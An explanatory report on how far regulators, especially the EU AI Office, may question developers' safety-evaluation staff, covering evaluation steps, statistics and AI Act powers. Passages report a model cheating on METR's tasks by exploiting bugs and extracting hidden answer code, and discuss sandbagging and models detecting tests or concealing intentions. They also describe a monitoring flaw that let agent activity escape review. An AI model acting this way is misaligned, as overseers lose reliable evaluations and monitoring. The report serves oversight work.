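# How far regulators may question AI developers' safety evaluation staff

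## Who runs a developer's safety evaluations, and why question them?

Companies that develop the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. These tests are called safety evaluations, a term that also covers tests of whether a model behaves dangerously of its own accord and whether its safeguards hold. An evaluation team of the developer's employees designs the tests, runs them and decides what the results mean. Outside bodies test models too, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that they have mostly worked through external interfaces, without seeing the company's internal systems and practices. Governments therefore learn about a developer's own testing largely from documents the company writes. Whether a regulator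 should also be able to question the evaluation team depends first on how much of the team's work those documents leave out.

### System cards and safety cases

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers safeguards, honesty, user wellbeing, signs of sabotage or cheating, and the dangerous-capability tests that the company's own safety policy requires (Anthropic, 2026). Developers can revise a card after the model's release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and nineteen days later added a note to the model's card that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations, with Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix (OpenAI, 2026).

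A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their sketch, the objective is to keep the yearly chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause such an event, and evaluation reports supply the evidence. The scope states who can use the model and how much it can improve before the developer must write a new case. The reader is to presume the system unsafe until persuaded by the argument. Nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases, and critics there complain that they give false assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to review. A developer can simply list results in a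 system card, but in a safety case it has to explain why the results are enough, which gives an outsider a chain of reasoning to probe.

### One evaluation, step by step

Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons are the best-documented example. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 items that a system card should disclose about such tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies this checklist to three cards from spring 2025, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sample is small, ageing and limited to one field of risk, and Reed and colleagues believe that reporting has become more detailed over time. But these cards were among the most detailed at the time, so carelessness by the companies is unlikely to explain the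 gaps in them.

The team starts by choosing a threat, which means deciding who the attacker is and what currently holds that attacker back. In a worked example by McCaslin and colleagues, the attackers are a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, and the assumed obstacle is laboratory technique. If the real obstacle is something else, such as getting hold of materials, the rest of the evaluation measures the wrong thing. Developers often publish the threats that concern them most, in the card or in a separate safety policy. The checklist has no item for threats that the team considered and dropped, and part of that reasoning may be too sensitive to publish. AISI, the British government's testing institute, notes in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that detailed risk modelling often draws on highly sensitive information about paths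 to harm.

An employee next writes the questions or picks an existing set, and chooses the format, which can decide the result. OpenAI gave o3 a set of virology troubleshooting questions with one correct choice each, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. The test's designers later ran both models on a harder version, which required picking every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Nobody hid anything, since OpenAI had disclosed the format and the designers had not yet published their recommendation on format when the card came out. But a reader of the card would still have concluded that the new model was no better at virology than the old one. Cards commonly outline the test, but Reed and colleagues found no sample question in any of the three, even for a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons. Trial runs and commitments made before testing are even harder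 to trace. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for gathering published results into a common format, deliberately omits them.

Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, further training or the removal of safeguards. The team must judge when to stop trying. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task or that the team gave up early, and the score alone does not show which. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that tests may allow less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than users will later have. Cards usually describe elicitation in general terms, and none of the three gave full details. The team must also choose which version of the model to test. An earlier review, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), found that companies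 rarely reported results both with and without safeguards, though OpenAI had done so for o1.

The next step is grading the answers. Multiple-choice answers can be graded automatically, but open answers need an expert or a second model using an expert's marking scheme. An employee judges whether that grader is reliable and decides what to do with runs that failed because a tool crashed or the model refused. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of one such check, in which the company drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its dangerous-capability tests and had a model screen them for refusals and for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Coverage of these matters is uneven even within a single card. For one biology test, the o3 card at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable checklist items, and for another, 8 of 22. The checklist has an item for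 the number of runs the team conducted but no separate item for runs it discarded.

To interpret a score, the team has to compare it with a threshold. In the worked example, a result below 60%, the score of a science undergraduate, counts as strong evidence that the model lacks the dangerous skill, while a higher one only calls for more testing. An employee chose that figure, and it matters whether they did so before or after seeing the result. The Gemini card compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the comparison, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. None of the three cards specified concretely what results would have changed the company's conclusion.

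Applying a safety threshold takes more judgment when it is defined in words rather than numbers. OpenAI explains in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model meets the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Someone had to judge how many systems that requires. Anthropic also seems to be moving toward relying more on judgment. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of one of its system cards, the company's 2026 policy puts less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

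The last step is sign-off, when responsible staff accept a conclusion and the company acts on it. The card records the conclusion but shows less of how the team reached it. In the card for Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic concludes that the model is not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. A critical forum post, *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, says the equivalent conclusion for Opus 4.6 rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 people. If that is right, the decisive evidence was already staff testimony, collected by the company itself. Because teams often work under intense time pressure, McCaslin and colleagues want cards to state how long the team had to interpret the results and whether anyone notably disagreed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that published information rarely shows whether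 a company softened or withheld negative findings.

### Kinds of access and kinds of questioning

An outsider who wants to fill these gaps can ask for access to documents, the model or people. Documents include test transcripts, incident logs and the minutes of the meeting that approved a release. Access to the model lets outsiders run their own tests, ideally on a version without safeguards and on the internal systems that monitor and confine it. Access to people covers interviews, questionnaires, demonstrations and attending meetings. Charnock and colleagues argue that most assessments will need a combination, because each source can be used to check the others. For instance, an outsider can see from the logs which runs took place and ask an engineer why the team repeated one of them.

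Questioning can range from a voluntary conversation to examination under a legal duty to answer. Suppose an official wants to know how many runs the team discarded. In a voluntary conversation, the employee can decline to answer, the company can set the topics beforehand, and the official's notes may be the only record. A recorded interview puts the answer on file, so the official can compare it with the logs or with what a colleague says later. Some laws grant an interview power, which is a right to question named people or staff and record their replies, without obliging anyone to reply. Examination under a legal duty to answer goes further because the law penalizes silence or false answers. It also brings in lawyers and raises the question of what a witness may refuse to say.

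### Who asks

A regulator enforces rules and can penalise companies that break them. The clearest example is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models (models that can do many distinct tasks). An employee who talks to the AI Office may be giving it evidence against her employer.

Staff at government testing institutes, by contrast, talk to developers' evaluation teams as fellow specialists. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, a centre in the Commerce Department, test models by agreement with the developers. In an early account of its work, AISI asked for companies' internal results, so that it could calibrate its own, and for regular technical discussions before and during testing with the employees who know most about evaluating the model. It also wrote that the science was too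 young for such tests to certify a model as safe.

A private auditor has only the access its contract grants. Brundage and colleagues list staff interviews among the kinds of access auditors need. They report that the terms of present arrangements rarely become public and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. As Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) write in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, whoever decides on access in effect holds a veto over the scrutiny. The broadest access goes to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with nearly the same access as its own staff. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, placed one person at Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such assessors.

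Legislative committees question people in order to write laws and to hold companies to account in public. An open hearing suits questions about who made a decision and why, but it is a poor place for an evaluator to explain how she got a model to describe handling a pathogen.

### The arguments for and against

The steps above give the main reason to question staff. The people involved remember failed runs, doubts and dissent, which the checklists that shape written reports scarcely cover. Staff also have practical knowledge that nobody wrote down, and a questioner, unlike someone reading a document, can follow up an unexpected answer immediately. Charnock and colleagues think that comparing formal accounts with what staff say would make an assessor more confident that the company is withholding nothing important. That is plausible, though they base it on first principles and a couple of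 short pilots.

Developers also have a commercial interest in the result. Anderljung and colleagues cite the tobacco companies, which concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years. That example shows that firms have done this, but it doesn't establish whether AI developers do. Their other point, that a company may have reasons not to look for a problem in the first place, seems more useful here. A test that nobody ran produces no document to request, but an official can ask an employee which tests the team proposed and did not carry out.

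Interviews also have drawbacks. They take up the time of people who are often already testing to a deadline, and few outsiders are qualified to conduct them. An engineer may also reveal a method that rivals would pay for, since the company has less control over a conversation than over a document its lawyers have read. Charnock and colleagues expect staff to say more in informal conversation than through formal channels, including concerns they have not raised with management, which a regulator would welcome but a company might not.

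Questioning may also make employees less candid with each other. If they expect an outsider to hear or read what they say, they may censor themselves or move awkward discussions to channels the outsider cannot see. If many did this, a regulator would gain interviews but lose the honest internal record against which to check them. Written statements could supply some of the missing information. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that developers give yes-or-no attestations about their internal test runs, including whether any results conflicted. These take little effort and expose little information, but they cover only what the form's drafters thought to ask.

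A last objection is that testing the system directly reveals more than interviewing staff, who can report only what they know. METR's assessor at Anthropic found that changing a single setting caused the company's monitoring software to misclassify its AI agents' activity, so that much of that activity would probably have escaped review. An interview could hardly have revealed this flaw, which was one of several that had been unknown until then. But direct testing also has limits. Like the company's own team, an outside tester who gets a low score can't be sure whether a better attempt would have raised it, and the developer's staff are the people who have already tried. AISI, whose main business is testing models, listed elicitation techniques among the things it wanted those staff to discuss.

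## How deep do questions about qualifications, methods and data need to go?

An official meeting an evaluation team has to decide how much detail to ask for. The answer to a general question, such as whether the team trusts its result, will mostly repeat what is already in the system card. Demanding everything would take weeks and expose secrets without necessarily settling anything. Courts have faced a similar problem for decades, because judges without scientific training must decide whether a jury should hear a scientist's testimony. American law has the best-developed criteria for this, and they make a useful first list of questions, although parts of them fit an evaluation team badly.

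### What American courts require of an expert

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets the conditions under which an expert may give an opinion in a US federal court. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses*, the witness may be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The side calling the witness must also show that the expertise will help the court, that the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data and on reliable principles and methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

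The rule became stricter in 2023. As *Rule 702 Expert Testimony After the 2023 Amendments* explains, the text now explicitly requires the side calling the expert to show that all this is "more likely than not". *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* describes two of the complaints behind the change, that forensic experts routinely stated their conclusions with more certainty than their methods supported, and that federal courts were ignoring the conditions about sufficient data and reliable application. An evaluation team can go wrong in the same ways. It may write that a model cannot do something when the evidence shows only that the team did not get it to do so, or it may run a respected test on the wrong version of the model.

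American judges decide whether a method is reliable using a list of factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case. They ask whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant field generally accepts it. The Court meant the list as a flexible guide, and in 1999 it extended the approach to engineers and other technical experts.

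The factor about wrong answers is probably the hardest for an evaluation team to address. The dangerous error is a test that misses a real ability, and a team can estimate how often this happens only by trying the test on models that it knows to have the ability. An official can ask whether anyone did so. The factor about standards is also difficult. The working paper *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) found no existing standards for evaluations of general-purpose models. Some guidance has appeared since. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government testing institutes, published a best-practice document in July on automated evaluations, in which software grades the model's answers. It covers the choice of evaluation, the protocol and elicitation experiments, the code, the tracking of results, and debugging. Such guidance isn't binding,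 but an official can use it to ask where a team did something different and why.

Rule 702 fits less well in other respects, because it assumes one witness who can defend an entire opinion. In an evaluation, a biologist may write the questions, an engineer run them and a manager accept the conclusion, and none of them can vouch for the whole evaluation. An official therefore needs to find out who can answer for each step, and may need to hear from several people.

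Rule 702 also governs whether a judge lets the jury hear the expert at all. A regulator has no jury to protect and little reason to throw out a weak test, which can still be informative. Completing a dangerous task in a weak test is good evidence that a model can do the task, but failing is almost no evidence that it can't. Regulators should therefore question methods more closely when the results are reassuring than when they are alarming, a distinction Rule 702 doesn't make.

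"More likely than not" is also too low a standard for a safety argument, because such an argument depends on many claims. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a seven-component fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the overall claim, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each component. If each component had only a 51% chance of being true, all seven would be true less than 1% of the time. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the claim needs all of them, so a case with several separate lines of support could require less confidence in each component. Barrett and colleagues nonetheless expect the problem to be worse for a complete safety case.

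### The team's qualifications

Europe has a more specific standard for the people who run safety evaluations. Providers of general-purpose AI models can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, signatories promise that their evaluation teams will combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question. The chapter lists three signs of such expertise: a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent research or engineering experience; having designed an evaluation method that others have reviewed or widely use; and three years' work in a directly relevant field, or its equivalent where the field is new. These are only indications, and "equivalent" is a broad term, so someone without a degree who is very good at getting models to misbehave could easily qualify.

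The same appendix covers the team's resources, which are probably the more revealing thing to ask about. Signatories promise adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, a version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise enough computing power to repeat runs, engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that might artificially lower the score, and enough time. For most risks and methods, the chapter gives at least 20 business days as appropriate. Eminent biologists with four days and a model that keeps refusing may produce a worse result than a less distinguished team with a month. Signatories must describe these resources to the AI Office in a report on each model, so an official can compare the description with what the staff remember.

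The AI Office is working on a way to score outside evaluators hired by developers on both qualification and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should have expertise in the field of risk and the skills to evaluate models, and should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The AI Office presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026, attended by experts from 19 organisations, and published a report on it in October. Participants generally liked the proposal but raised concerns and suggested clearer criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office describes the report as its current view, which may change. The workshop did not cover experts whom the Commission itself may appoint, according to the Commission's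 *Call for participants* (2026).

A developer's own team could never pass the independence half of such a score, because the developer pays the team's salaries. An official can still find out how much pressure the team was under. The European Commission's chapter lists suitable incentives and sufficient independence for risk staff among the signs of a healthy risk culture. So an official could reasonably ask who could overrule the team, whether anyone did, and whether a late launch would have cost the evaluators money.

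For most purposes, examining the team makes more sense than examining individuals, because one person's gap doesn't matter if a colleague fills it. The official can name the skills the evaluation required, such as virology, statistics and experience in fine-tuning models, and ask who supplied each. Individual qualifications matter where a conclusion depends on one person's judgment. If a single virologist marked all the open answers, her experience with the relevant techniques is part of the evidence, and the official should ask the same questions about her that a court would.

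Even then, privacy limits how far the questions should go. EU data-protection law, which binds the Commission as well as companies, allows them to collect only the personal data that a purpose requires. A person's training and relevant work meet that condition, but salary history, health and performance reviews normally don't. Security is another reason for restraint, because a list of named people who know how to get dangerous biological information out of a model would interest hostile governments. A developer could instead describe the team by role and let an official check the CVs on its premises. The regulator could then verify a claim about the team's combined competence without keeping a file on each employee.

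### Questions about methods

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulation should make developers identify and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. These include the assumptions that the team has considered all the important threats, that the test task is a valid proxy for the dangerous one, and that elicitation was adequate. The paper also argues that many such assumptions can't currently be justified well. If so, a candid evaluator will sometimes have to answer "we don't know", and evaluators will soon stop giving that answer if regulators punish them for it.

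Signatories of the European code promise evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, three of the four qualities that Paskov and colleagues had proposed. A result has internal validity if it is true within the test and not a product of, say, the phrasing of the questions. It has external validity if it predicts what the model will do elsewhere. It is reproducible if others using the same data, code and conditions get consistent results. As an example of weak external validity, the working paper cites Meta's tests of whether Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests. Users could cheaply remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and the tests did not account for this. An official could have discovered the gap by asking only whether the team had tested the version of the model that an attacker would use.

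The most useful questions about elicitation are what the team tried and in what order, how much each attempt added to the score, and whether the score was still rising when the team stopped. If the last change of prompt added eight points, another change might have raised the score further. Signatories of the code promise to match the elicitation abilities of the attackers they have in mind, so an official can also ask what resources those attackers would have and whether the team used as much. Developers vary in what they publish about elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed, and one entry mentions "pass@5" results, which credit a model if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 30% of single attempts will succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time,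 if the attempts are independent. An official should therefore ask whether the team compared the single-attempt or the five-attempt success rate with its threshold.

Graders introduce errors of their own. Suppose a model answers 65% of questions correctly and the threshold is 60%. If the grader wrongly rejects one correct answer in ten and makes no other mistakes, the reported score is 58.5%, and the model appears to fall below the threshold. So the official needs to know how often the grader agreed with human experts, on how many answers, and whether its mistakes tended to raise or lower the score.

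How a team grades refusals is partly a value judgment. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, reasoning that a model that refuses may well be able to do the task. This is the cautious choice because it risks overstating the model's ability rather than missing it. Martino Lena finds it defensible but objects that the system card doesn't identify it as a value judgment. Expertise in statistics can't settle which error is worse, but an official can ask who made the choice, what the alternative was, and what the score would have been under it.

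The official should ask about the safety margin as well as the date on which the team set its threshold. Signatories of the code promise a margin that accounts for uncertainties, including possible under-elicitation. The team should be able to say how large the margin is and what kind of error it allows for, not just that it exists.

Stopping rules determine when a team ends its testing, and they matter even when everyone is honest. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of runs, and a team would be reassured by one success or none in ten. A single batch of ten will reassure the team about 15% of the time. If the team finds a reason to repeat the batch twice, the chance that at least one of the three looks reassuring rises to 38%. Teams often have a good reason to repeat a batch, such as a crashed tool. An official should ask who decided on the repeat, whether that person had seen the scores, and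 whether the team would have repeated a batch that looked reassuring.

The remaining difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and respond by acting more safely than it would in ordinary use, or by hiding an ability. A team can look for signs of this by reading the model's written reasoning and by comparing its behaviour in realistic and obviously artificial settings. An official should ask how often the model's reasoning mentioned a test, and what the team did with those runs. The official should also ask whether training penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, because this could teach it to conceal its intentions. Outsiders can hardly detect such training by testing the model, but the people who trained it know whether it took place.

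### Looking for defeaters

These questions cover each part of an evaluation in turn. An official can also start from the conclusion and look for reasons the argument for it may fail, which safety engineers call defeaters. Suppose a developer argues that its model can't help with cyberattacks because the model failed a set of hacking tasks. Possible defeaters are that the tasks were unlike real attacks, that the model had too little time, that it deliberately underperformed, or that criminals have better tools than the evaluation team used. Any one of these, if true, could make the test result irrelevant.

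Barrett and colleagues argue that developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems, so the search for defeaters needs challengers from both inside and outside the company, whose explicit aim should be to find flaws in the reasoning. An official interviewing an evaluation team could take this role, but it may be easier and more productive to ask which doubts people raised during the evaluation, how the team dealt with each, and which ones it left unresolved. If the team recalls no doubts, either the evaluation was unusually easy or the team did not look very hard for problems.

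Signatories of the code already have to put part of this in writing. Their report to the AI Office must justify the conclusion that a model's risks are acceptable and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. An interviewer can start from these conditions, which amount to the developer's own list of defeaters, and then ask how the company would notice if one of them came about.

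Putting numbers on these doubts is harder. Barrett and colleagues propose using language models to estimate the probabilities, in place of the usual panel of human experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but they can still be wrong. The researchers found it hard in general to quantify confidence, and thought the effort worthwhile mainly because it improves the safety case. If a developer says that it is 95% confident, the useful question for an official is which component of the safety case the developer is least sure of.

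### Which data to ask for

Staff can describe what they did, but some answers mean little unless the official can compare them with data. "The data" can refer to several things, and what the official can learn depends on which is meant.

| Data | What a questioner can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Summary scores | Whether the result is above or below the threshold | How many runs there were and how much they varied |
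| Per-run results | The average, the uncertainty, and whether a few tasks account for the score | Why a run failed |
| Transcripts (the record of what the model wrote and did in a run) | Whether the model refused, cheated, hit a software fault or mentioned being tested | Whether the selected transcripts are typical |
| Discarded runs | Whether the exclusions pushed the score one way | Whether the team logged every run |
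| Test items | Whether the tasks resemble the danger and the answer key is right | How the model performed on them |

An official who sees only summary scores has to take nearly everything on trust. UK AISI advises evaluators to report each evaluation separately, along with the elicitation used and estimates of uncertainty. An outsider can estimate the uncertainty from per-run results, which are usually harmless to share because they contain only task labels and outcomes. Transcripts and test items are much more sensitive, and how to protect them is a separate question.

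Under the European Commission's chapter, the report to the AI Office must contain all relevant evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show an official what a test looks like, but they can easily miss a fault. If a fault affected one run in ten, five random transcripts would include an example only 41% of the time. The official would need 29 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing one. The AI Office can ask for a larger random sample, and it has reason to do so whenever a conclusion depends on a low score. It should also ask how the developer drew the sample, because transcripts that an employee picked as representative aren't random.

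Officials need to ask directly about discarded runs, since these don't appear in a summary score. The easiest check is to compare the number of runs in the logs with the number behind the reported score and ask about the difference. Most explanations will be routine, but they can show whether the exclusions raised or lowered the score. If the team discarded eleven failures caused by a broken tool and no successes, the exclusions raised the score, which makes a reassuringly low result more credible. If the team discarded mainly successes because they looked like cheating, the exclusions lowered the score, and the official should ask how the team identified cheating.

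### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026) encountered this last problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. METR summarises results on these tasks as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. Cheating meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

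The result depends almost entirely on how one scores those attempts. Counting them as failures, METR's standard method, gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Excluding them gives 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

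Each rule depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task in the permitted way, and counting it as success treats an exploit as equal to a solution. If a developer's team met the same behaviour and published only "11 hours", the figure would be correct, but readers would not know that another defensible rule gives a figure six times as large.

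An official who knew only the single figure would have to ask how the team treated cheating and what the figure would be under other scoring rules. METR says that the measurement depends on how it detects cheating as well as how it scores it, so the official should also ask how many flagged and how many unflagged attempts a person reviewed. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so it is worth asking what the instructions prohibited, and whether anyone fixed the bugs and ran the affected tasks again. The date of the scoring rule matters too. METR used its existing method, so it could not have picked the rule to suit the result.

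But a regulator might have needed to know more about METR's other evidence than about the precise time horizon. Although METR considered none of the three figures robust, it still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An official should therefore ask OpenAI's staff next whether the model cheated on those benchmarks as well, and how OpenAI counted any cheating.

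The cheating was also evidence about safety. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly and that OpenAI detected and reported incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. But METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR had seen this model reason about its test environment. An official who hears that the next model cheats less should therefore ask what changed in its training before treating this as good news.

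### Three runs in ten, then six

AISI's work on cyberattacks is a simpler case. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model tries to carry out an attack from start to finish. In 2026 AISI reported that a model had finished one of its ranges in 3 of 10 runs. It later reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model) had done so in 6 of 10. The model's ability appears to have doubled.

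Ten runs can't support a claim that strong. For 3 successes in 10, the exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 7%, the rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, to about 65%, the rate at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 6 in 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps widely with the first. If the versions were equally good and nine of the twenty runs succeeded in total, a gap of three or more successes between them would arise by chance about 37% of the time. AISI would have needed between forty and fifty runs of each version to reliably detect a real rise from 30% to 60%.

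The model may still have improved. Later versions often are better, and the result is what one would expect if this one was. But because of the overlap, the two scores can't show it on their own. An official should ask whether both versions had the same tools, prompts and computing budget, because a better setup could also explain the rise. The official should also ask whether AISI fixed the number of runs beforehand and whether it left any out. Results for each run would show how far the model got in the seven unsuccessful ones, without revealing how the attack worked. A model that got stuck just before the end in those runs is more worrying than one that usually failed at the beginning.

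How much this matters depends on what the developer claims. If it claims that the model can't complete such an attack, the first three successes refute that, provided they were genuine. Even a 7% success rate would give an attacker who can make thirty independent attempts a nearly 90% chance of succeeding at least once. More runs would not make the claim true, so a regulator would do better to ask about safeguards or how closely the range resembles a defended network. If the developer instead claims that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one, the number of runs matters a great deal, because ten runs of each version are too few to tell.

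The same arithmetic applies to reassuring results. If a team reports no successes in ten runs, the upper limit on the model's success rate is still about 31%. An official who is told that a model never completed a task should therefore ask how many runs the team did.

### When a question goes too deep

These examples suggest that a question goes too deep if no plausible answer to it could change the safety conclusion. Before asking, an official should be able to name the conclusion, describe an answer the team might plausibly give, and explain how that answer would weaken or overturn the conclusion.

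The test permits some very technical questions. For example, a regulator could ask how a grader handled crashed runs if the model scored two points below the threshold, because the answer could move the model across it. If the model scored forty points below, the same question would probably waste an engineer's time. The direction of a possible error also matters. Counting refusals as successes can only raise a capability score, so if a model still falls below the threshold even then, more questions about refusals can't reveal a hidden danger in the result.

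The test also rules out some questions a regulator might like to ask. An official may need to know that the team fine-tuned the model to bring out its abilities, how much this raised the score, and whether the gains had levelled off, but the exact fine-tuning procedure rarely adds anything. It is also relevant whether a test question deals with the hardest step in making a weapon, but an outside expert can often judge this without the official taking a copy of the question. A developer's plans for its next product normally have no bearing on whether the present one is safe.

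Barrett and colleagues describe a related way to decide which doubts a developer should deal with first. They consider how much a doubt could lower confidence in the main claim, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be correct, and how much effort it would take to resolve. An official with a dozen questions and two hours could rank the questions in much the same way.

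Small doubts complicate the test because several can matter together even when none matters alone. In the example with seven components, lowering confidence in one from 99.3% to 97% reduces confidence in the overall claim from 95% to 93%, which would probably change no decision. Lowering all seven to 97% reduces it to 81%. An official should therefore be able to ask a group of questions if the official can explain how the answers could jointly change the conclusion.

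Relevance is also hard to judge because nobody knows the answer to a question in advance, and a developer that wants to avoid a question will tend to call it irrelevant. The developer therefore can't be the only one to decide what is relevant. But if the regulator decides alone, the relevance test may not limit its questions, which is one reason to want a neutral adjudicator.

The test also requires the developer to give reasons for its conclusion. If a developer has published only scores and a verdict, an official can't tell which questions matter and has grounds for asking nearly all of them. Developers that want fewer questions therefore have an incentive to write a proper safety case.

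## What can the European Commission require of evaluation staff?

The European Commission can already ask a developer most of the previous section's questions, as long as it addresses them to the company in writing. It can also order the company to let it test the model. But under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, it can't require the evaluation team to give interviews. The Act has included an interview power since July 2026, but only in its rules on AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, not in its rules on the models inside them. Whether the Commission can interview evaluation staff therefore depends largely on how far an inspection of a product can cover the testing of its model.

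Developers, which the Act calls providers, have had duties concerning their models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later. In the meantime, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The Office still prefers to try these dialogues first and may use its formal powers where they are not enough.

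### Documents and written answers

Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may demand the documentation the Act requires a developer to draw up, and any additional information the Commission needs to assess whether the developer complies. It may also send a request because the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, has asked for one. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

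These terms are broad. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, so questions about discarded runs, elicitation, graders and when thresholds were set bear on compliance.

However, the company answers through its authorised representatives or lawyers, and it remains fully responsible if the answers are wrong. An evaluator who thought the team stopped testing too early might help draft the reply and then see a manager cut her doubt to half a sentence. The Commission would not know, and a follow-up question would take another letter and another deadline. Written questions do have advantages over an interview, because the team can check its logs before answering and the company can't claim afterwards that an engineer misspoke.

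### Structured dialogue

The AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the developer before sending a request for information or before requesting access to a model. The European Commission's *Article 92* lists the topics for a dialogue before an access request, which are closer to an evaluation team's work: the internal testing of the model, the internal safeguards against systemic risks, and the developer's other measures to reduce those risks. Of everything in the rules on models, this dialogue comes closest to a conversation with the people who ran the tests.

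The dialogue is still with the company, and neither article specifies who must attend, requires a record or obliges anyone to answer. Refusing to take part isn't on the list of conduct the Commission can fine. A developer could send a lawyer and someone from its policy team. But if they can't explain why the evaluation team repeated a batch of runs, the AI Office can follow up with a formal request or its own evaluation, so most developers would presumably rather bring an engineer who can explain it.

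An invitation to a structured dialogue also has a legal effect on the developer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines, gives the Commission five years to fine a developer for an infringement, and the invitation restarts that period. An evaluator who attends may therefore be taking part in an investigation, even if the tone is friendly. It is unclear whether a false statement in a dialogue could lead to a fine. Article 101 of the AI Act penalises a developer that fails to comply with a request under Article 91 "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The quoted phrase may cover only replies to a request, or anything the developer tells the AI Office.

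### Testing the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model after consulting the Board, which is made up of member state representatives. It may do this to check whether the developer complies with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, without having to request documents first. The Act mentions a formal alert from the scientific panel as a particular reason to do so.

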